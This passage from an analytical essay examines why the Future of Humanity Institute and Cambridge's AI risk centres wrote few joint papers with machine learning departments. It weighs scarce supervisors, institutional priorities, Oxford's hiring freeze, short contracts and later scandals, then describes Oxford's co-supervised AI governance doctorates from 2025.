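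The case that the ties affected research is fairly strong for Mindermann, who did technical safety research at FHI before his doctorate, and weaker for Farquhar, whose job there was in policy. Bhatt had CFI's support, but his subject was already close to what Weller's colleagues in Engineering worked on.

Steinhardt's comments on the database suggest a less demanding standard. He thought others would have written, within about three years, papers similar to the ones he was defending, but that it was unreasonable to deny credit on those grounds. By the same reasoning, a centre that brought someone into safety research three years early would deserve credit for those three years, which could be valuable in a field moving as fast as AI.

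Researchers could have measured such effects by comparing the later careers of students who narrowly won FHI's doctoral scholarships with those of students who narrowly missed out, since all the candidates already had places at Oxford. However, the first round had at most eight awards, so only a very large difference would have been distinguishable from chance.

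## Why there were so few joint projects

Any explanation for why the centres and departments collaborated so little has to apply to Cambridge as well as Oxford. It also has to explain why none of the papers in the loose count appeared before 2018.

Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes Lewis Hammond as an AI researcher who joined FHI in 2019. This connects Hammond's paper on causal games to FHI, so the loose count rises from 13 to 14, ten of them FHI's. The strict count stays the same because none of the paper's authors gave FHI as an affiliation.

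The table ranks five explanations by the evidence for them.

| Explanation | Oxford | Cambridge | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few scientists made the centres' questions their own research | Two supervisors account for eight of FHI's ten papers | One supervisor accounts for all three papers from Engineering | Strong |
| The centres preferred other work | FHI put AI strategy first | CSER seems to have had no technical AI researcher before 2020 | Fairly strong |
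| University rules | Kept out senior scientists, then froze hiring | No similar freeze known | Strong for FHI after 2020, otherwise limited |
| Short contracts and the pull of companies | Leike left within months | Krueger left a faculty post | Weak |
| Controversies of 2022 and 2023 | Began two years after the freeze | None comparable known | Very weak |

### Too few supervisors

Eleven of the 14 papers are linked to three people in the departments, Gal, Weller and Osborne. Gal's students and colleagues account for four and Weller's for three. Michael Cohen, whom Osborne very probably supervised, wrote the other four. Oxford had three departments with machine learning researchers and Cambridge had at least two, so most of the people who could have supervised such work took no part in it.

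At least four doctoral students in Gal's group had links to FHI, which shows how much difference one willing supervisor could make. Two more groups like it would have brought the number of such students to about a dozen, if enough suitable candidates had applied.

This concentration could also have arisen if the centres had never approached anyone else, but there are other signs that supervisors were scarce. Adam Gleave judged that students outside Berkeley often had to work on something other than safety. Even Jan Brauner, who held an FHI scholarship, turned to safety only towards the end of his doctorate.

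The scepticism that Sandberg recalls among AI practitioners probably contributed, and he adds that many of FHI's topics were once derided. This is an insider's recollection, and he does not place any of the sceptics in Oxford or Cambridge. The explanation is still plausible, because a doctoral student needs publishable results within three or four years, and a supervisor who doubted the field would have risked the student's career by approving a joint project.

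The Future of Humanity Institute tried to win over machine learning researchers by going to their conferences. Its staff attended at least four of the main ones in 2016, as part of what the institute called a strategy for deeper integration with the machine learning community. The first papers with Oxford's scientists followed in 2018 and 2019. The conferences may have helped, but AI also advanced quickly in those years, which made concerns about it easier to take seriously.

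Some scientists were sympathetic from the start. Wooldridge and Weller both won grants for ethics or safety projects in 2015, and Ghahramani helped lead CFI. But none of the three made catastrophic risk from AI their main subject, and professors with full research programmes have little time for projects outside them.

### What a post in a technical department changes

Professors in technical departments can be the main supervisors of doctoral students, but Owain Evans could not at FHI, at least not on his own authority. Interns did much of his group's work, and they soon left.

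David Krueger held such a post at Cambridge from 2021. According to a summary of his start-up grant, a professor with a safety laboratory could train a steady supply of new researchers. He soon had doctoral students, who contributed with him to the papers on goal misgeneralisation and reward hacking.

But neither paper had a co-author from CSER. Krueger could admit students, raise money and choose problems without the centre, so his post increased technical safety research in Cambridge without producing joint papers. At Berkeley, Stuart Russell avoided this split by founding a centre himself, so his group's papers come from both a centre and a computer science department.

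CFI also had a professor among its leaders, but this had less effect. Ghahramani's group continued to study uncertainty, and the technical papers that CFI supported in Cambridge came through Weller. A professor's title at a centre therefore seems to matter less than whether their research addresses the centre's questions.

These comparisons are informative but far from controlled. Krueger had already worked on safety, and both he and Russell had ample funding. Someone with the same post and no money would have achieved less. A faculty post doesn't guarantee continuity. Krueger left Cambridge after at most about four years, roughly the length of one doctorate. Mila now also lists him as a member of Russell's centre.

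### What the centres chose to work on

In its review of 2016, the Future of Humanity Institute said it had a comparative advantage in AI strategy, which covers questions such as how states and companies should act as AI becomes more powerful. An organisation has a comparative advantage in a kind of work if it gives up less other work to do it than others would.

Suppose a philosopher can write four strategy papers or one technical paper in a year, and a computer scientist can write one strategy paper or three technical ones. If both divide their time equally, they produce two and a half strategy papers and two technical ones. If each specialises, they produce four strategy papers and three technical ones. On these numbers, FHI was right to leave most technical work to others.

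FHI acted on this reasoning. Of the three researchers it hired for its main research areas in 2016, one worked on biotechnology policy, one on AI policy and one, Jan Leike, on machine learning. FHI planned to focus even more on strategy in 2017 and was recruiting an international relations specialist from an American university. The governance programme it launched that year grew into its largest team.

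The argument for specialising doesn't cover problems that need both kinds of knowledge. Studying whether an agent will resist being switched off, for example, requires deciding what counts as resistance and proving a theorem or training the agent. FHI worked on such problems, but mostly with DeepMind. Its preference for strategy helps explain why it did little technical work, but not why it did so little of that work with Oxford's own scientists.

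FHI also tried not to stay with a subject for long. Sandberg describes its method as finding a neglected topic, showing that progress was possible, attracting people to it and then moving on. FHI wound down its research on human enhancement from about 2010 and later handed its work on insurance to another Oxford institute. An organisation that expects to hand a subject on has less reason to build a laboratory or commit to a series of four-year doctorates. However, FHI was still working on technical safety ten years after hiring Armstrong.

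FHI's hiring preferences may have mattered as much. Bostrom told Ough that he wanted researchers who could work where there was no clear method yet. Sandberg says many applicants were too focused on narrow topics and not interested enough in connecting their research with other people's. Machine learning groups depend on that kind of focus. FHI's staff also had no teaching duties, which left them free to think but without an easy way to meet science students.

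At Cambridge, CSER spread a small team over biological, environmental and technological risks and has no papers in the loose count, while CFI planned technical projects from the beginning and has four. This difference fits the view that the centres' priorities affected the number of joint projects, although CFI also had more money for AI and closer ties to machine learning researchers.

### Rules on hiring, the freeze and the unspent grant

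Sandberg writes that FHI found it nearly impossible to arrange senior appointments in disciplines that belonged to another faculty, which would have included a professor of machine learning. FHI's own faculty also expected conventional academic careers, such as postdoctoral work at an elite university, which must have made it harder to hire engineers. These rules made the shortage of supervisors worse, because FHI could not recruit its own.

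But the rules did not stop FHI from hiring Armstrong, Dewey, Evans and Leike, or from writing papers with people elsewhere. Evans did not need permission to hire anyone in order to work with Gal's group on the lava study. For the years before 2020, the rules can more easily explain why FHI had no technical professor of its own than why it had so few partners.

The situation became much worse in 2020, when the Faculty of Philosophy stopped the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) from raising money and hiring. According to Ough, the hiring freeze began late that year, and the faculty occasionally relaxed it after negotiation. The governance team left the university in 2021 to escape the restrictions, and by June 2022 FHI's headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, according to FHI's closing statement. The institute closed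 on 16 April 2024.

The restrictions also left much of FHI's largest grant unspent. Open Philanthropy had offered up to £13.4 million over three years. It committed $12.25 million, or about £9.4 million at $1.30 to the pound, and made the rest conditional on successful hiring. Sandberg says, without giving a figure, that a large part of the grant remained unspent, first because the faculty had too little administrative capacity to hire people and then because of the freeze.

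The largest parts of the grant were for purposes other than joint projects. Unless FHI had changed its plans, most of the unspent money would not have gone to machine learning.

Ough reports one clear case of the rules blocking a technical project. Jan Kulveit, who worked at FHI from 2018 to 2023, led a project to forecast the first wave of COVID-19. He wanted to extend it to the whole world and had an offer of philanthropic money, partly to hire software engineers from outside the university. Accepting the grant proved too difficult for the university, and the expansion did not happen. Since the engineers would have come from outside, the expansion would not have been a collaboration with a department.

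The freeze can only partly explain the small number of joint projects. Eight of FHI's ten papers in the loose count date from 2020 or later. Some of that work began before the freeze, but most of the people doing it were doctoral students in the science departments, so it did not depend on FHI's ability to hire. The freeze probably reduced FHI's collaborations after 2020 by driving away the researchers who would have started them, but it cannot explain why there were so few in the previous 15 years or at Cambridge.

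### Who was to blame for the freeze?

Oxford has never publicly explained the freeze. When Ough sent it detailed questions, it replied with a general statement that it regularly considers the best structures for research and had decided to close FHI after doing so. A spokesperson quoted in Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University* called the decision difficult and thanked the researchers for an important contribution. Bostrom says the university told him it lacked the capacity to manage the institute, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

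FHI's staff blamed a slow and hostile bureaucracy. By one administrator's count, it took 308 emails to get a small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025) reports a former member of Bostrom's team as saying that FHI once lost a new recruit because the philosophy faculty was so slow. Bostrom thought the faculty was used to replacing one teacher of ancient philosophy with another every 40 years, whereas his institute needed to change direction quickly.

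The university had complaints too. FHI staff used the wrong email system and travelled without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the bills. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's former administrator, wrote that in his time FHI constantly suffered badly for being uncooperative. These were small matters, but FHI had also grown larger than the faculty responsible for it and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers, so the faculty could reasonably have worried about managing it.

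Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, told Ough that the faculty cared about well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI cared about ideas that could improve the world. This difference would probably have caused trouble in a computer science department too, since its staff also need publications, though mostly at conferences.

Sandberg accepts part of the blame, writing that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics" to build a stable relationship with its faculty. He adds that FHI several times misjudged how other parts of the university would receive its messages, and advises similar institutes to find friendly local people to act as go-betweens. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's training programme, was sharper in his August 2021 resignation letter. He praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of FHI's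 relations with the university, and that the institute had suffered for it.

The Global Priorities Institute also studied large questions about the future and outlived FHI in the same faculty, which suggests that the faculty's rules alone were not enough to close an institute. Ough describes it as less eccentric than FHI and easier for other academics to understand. But it was not trying to build a machine learning group, so its survival does not show that the faculty would have accepted one.

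FHI's senior staff considered joining an Oxford college or leaving the university, and they discussed a transfer to the Faculty of Physics. They suspected the philosophers of sabotaging the transfer, but Ough gives no evidence of sabotage. He mentions no similar talks with Computer Science or Engineering Science, whose researchers FHI most needed for technical work. If nobody in those departments wanted to take FHI in, or FHI never asked, its ties to them were weak in practice as well as formally.

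### Short contracts and the pull of companies

A researcher on a three-year contract would have needed a renewal to supervise a four-year doctorate to the end, and FHI offered to renew only about 30 per cent of its contracts. A department would understandably hesitate to rely on such researchers as supervisors.

Sandberg defends the short contracts because Oxford made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone and FHI wanted to take chances on unusual people. The contracts did not rule out longer commitments. Evans stayed for years, and a second supervisor can keep advising a student after changing jobs. University science departments also rely on researchers with short contracts for much of their work. Zachary Kenton, one of the lava study's two lead authors, was a postdoctoral researcher.

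Companies could offer research engineers and more computing power, which FHI could not. They also had more freedom to set salaries, because FHI had to follow Oxford's salary scales even when it had plenty of money. Leike's move to DeepMind is the clearest example of how this limited joint projects, because he would have been well placed to work with Oxford's departments.

DeepMind's partnership with FHI, which included weekly meetings in 2016, might also have left FHI's few technical researchers less time for local partners. But CSER had no such partnership and wrote no joint papers either. DeepMind also supported local research, helping to pay for Sören Mindermann's doctorate in Gal's group and some of Umang Bhatt's work at CFI. Berkeley's researchers could leave for companies too, yet Russell's centre was still productive. Short contracts and company jobs made collaboration harder for particular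 people, but there is little evidence that they kept the number of joint projects low.

### The controversies of 2022 and 2023

In the summer of 2022, some FHI staff were travelling to the Bahamas, where the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was planning to donate large sums to support work on the long-term future. His business collapsed that autumn, and the discovery of his fraud damaged those associated with him, including FHI and the effective altruism movement.

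In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a 1996 email in which he had written that black people were less intelligent than white people. Critics objected to both the email and the apology, and the university suspended him while it investigated. In August the university told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere. By then FHI had gone months with a director who could not speak to his staff.

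These events probably made FHI harder to save, but they came too late to explain the small number of joint projects. The freeze had begun two years before Bankman-Fried's business failed. In the forum thread *FHI has shut down yesterday*, a commenter who had taken part in a review of FHI's position at Oxford says its relations with the university were already "highly dysfunctional" before the email controversy. Bostrom says the university told him, when he asked, that the email had not influenced the closure.

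The scandals did not end every connection either. Gal, Evans, Brauner and Mindermann published their lie detector for language models in 2023, so at least one departmental scientist was still willing to work with people close to FHI.

FHI's poor reputation, an older problem, may have done more harm. An academic from another Oxford department told Ough that the philosophers did not seem to have much regard for the institute. If its own faculty thought little of it, scientists who knew FHI only from the press had little reason to think better of it. But this is a single second-hand impression, and it is hard to separate from general scepticism about AI safety.

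### Joint doctorates since 2025

Oxford has since begun to offer doctorates with a supervisor from each side, an arrangement FHI and the departments never clearly had. The university's doctoral training centre for autonomous intelligent machines and systems (AIMS CDT) advertised a place starting in October 2025 in *Fully Funded 4-year Doctoral Studentship*. Its partner is the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which researches AI policy. Osborne would supervise the technical side, and the Initiative would supply a policy supervisor. For a second place, starting in October 2026, AIMS CDT named Osborne and Robert Trager, the Initiative's co-directors.

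The student would work on technical AI governance, which means building the tools that rules for AI depend on. Possible projects include a way to verify how a developer trained a model and a way for outside auditors to examine a system without seeing private data. Such problems need both kinds of supervisor, because a check that engineers can build is useless if it doesn't establish what a regulator needs to know.

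These places are part of a larger programme. Under the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Studentship Structure*, students can either propose their own project to Computer Science or Engineering Science, or enter through AIMS and begin with a year of technical courses. Each student has one technical supervisor from one of those departments and one from governance, policy or law. FHI's scholarships did not require anyone at FHI to supervise the student.

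The programme also has its own funding. Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* (2025) records a grant of £4.25 million over four years, which also pays for postdoctoral researchers and visiting academics. The grant is about as large as the part of FHI's 2018 award that depended on hiring, which was roughly £4 million. Open Philanthropy recommended both grants, so the same funder has now paid for co-supervision at the same university.

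Of the possible explanations, the programme most clearly counts against the one that Oxford's general rules made joint supervision impossible. Students still apply to a department, which admits them. But the Initiative is part of the Oxford Martin School, so the programme does not show how the Faculty of Philosophy would have treated a similar proposal from FHI.

Osborne also directs AIMS, so the same professor helps to run both partners. FHI never had anyone in a comparable position, even though Sandberg counts Osborne among its staff. This difference strengthens the case that a committed scientist matters.

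Short contracts, however, are still used. In 2026, *Vacancies*, from the Oxford research group TSG Lab, advertised a two-year post at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative with a salary of £49,119 to £58,265. The programme has gone ahead anyway, probably because the students' technical supervisors have longer-term posts in the departments. FHI's reputation has not kept its former members out of the Initiative either, which lists Toby Ord as a senior researcher, Mindermann as a research affiliate and Allan Dafoe as a visiting fellow.

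Too much changed at once to say which difference was decisive. By 2025 AI safety was a respectable subject, governments wanted technical advice, and the host, the funding and the supervisors were all different. TSG Lab still describes the programme as one of few ways to get full funding for such work at Oxford. Students on the first four-year places should finish in about 2029, and until then their papers can't be compared with those of the students FHI shared with Gal.
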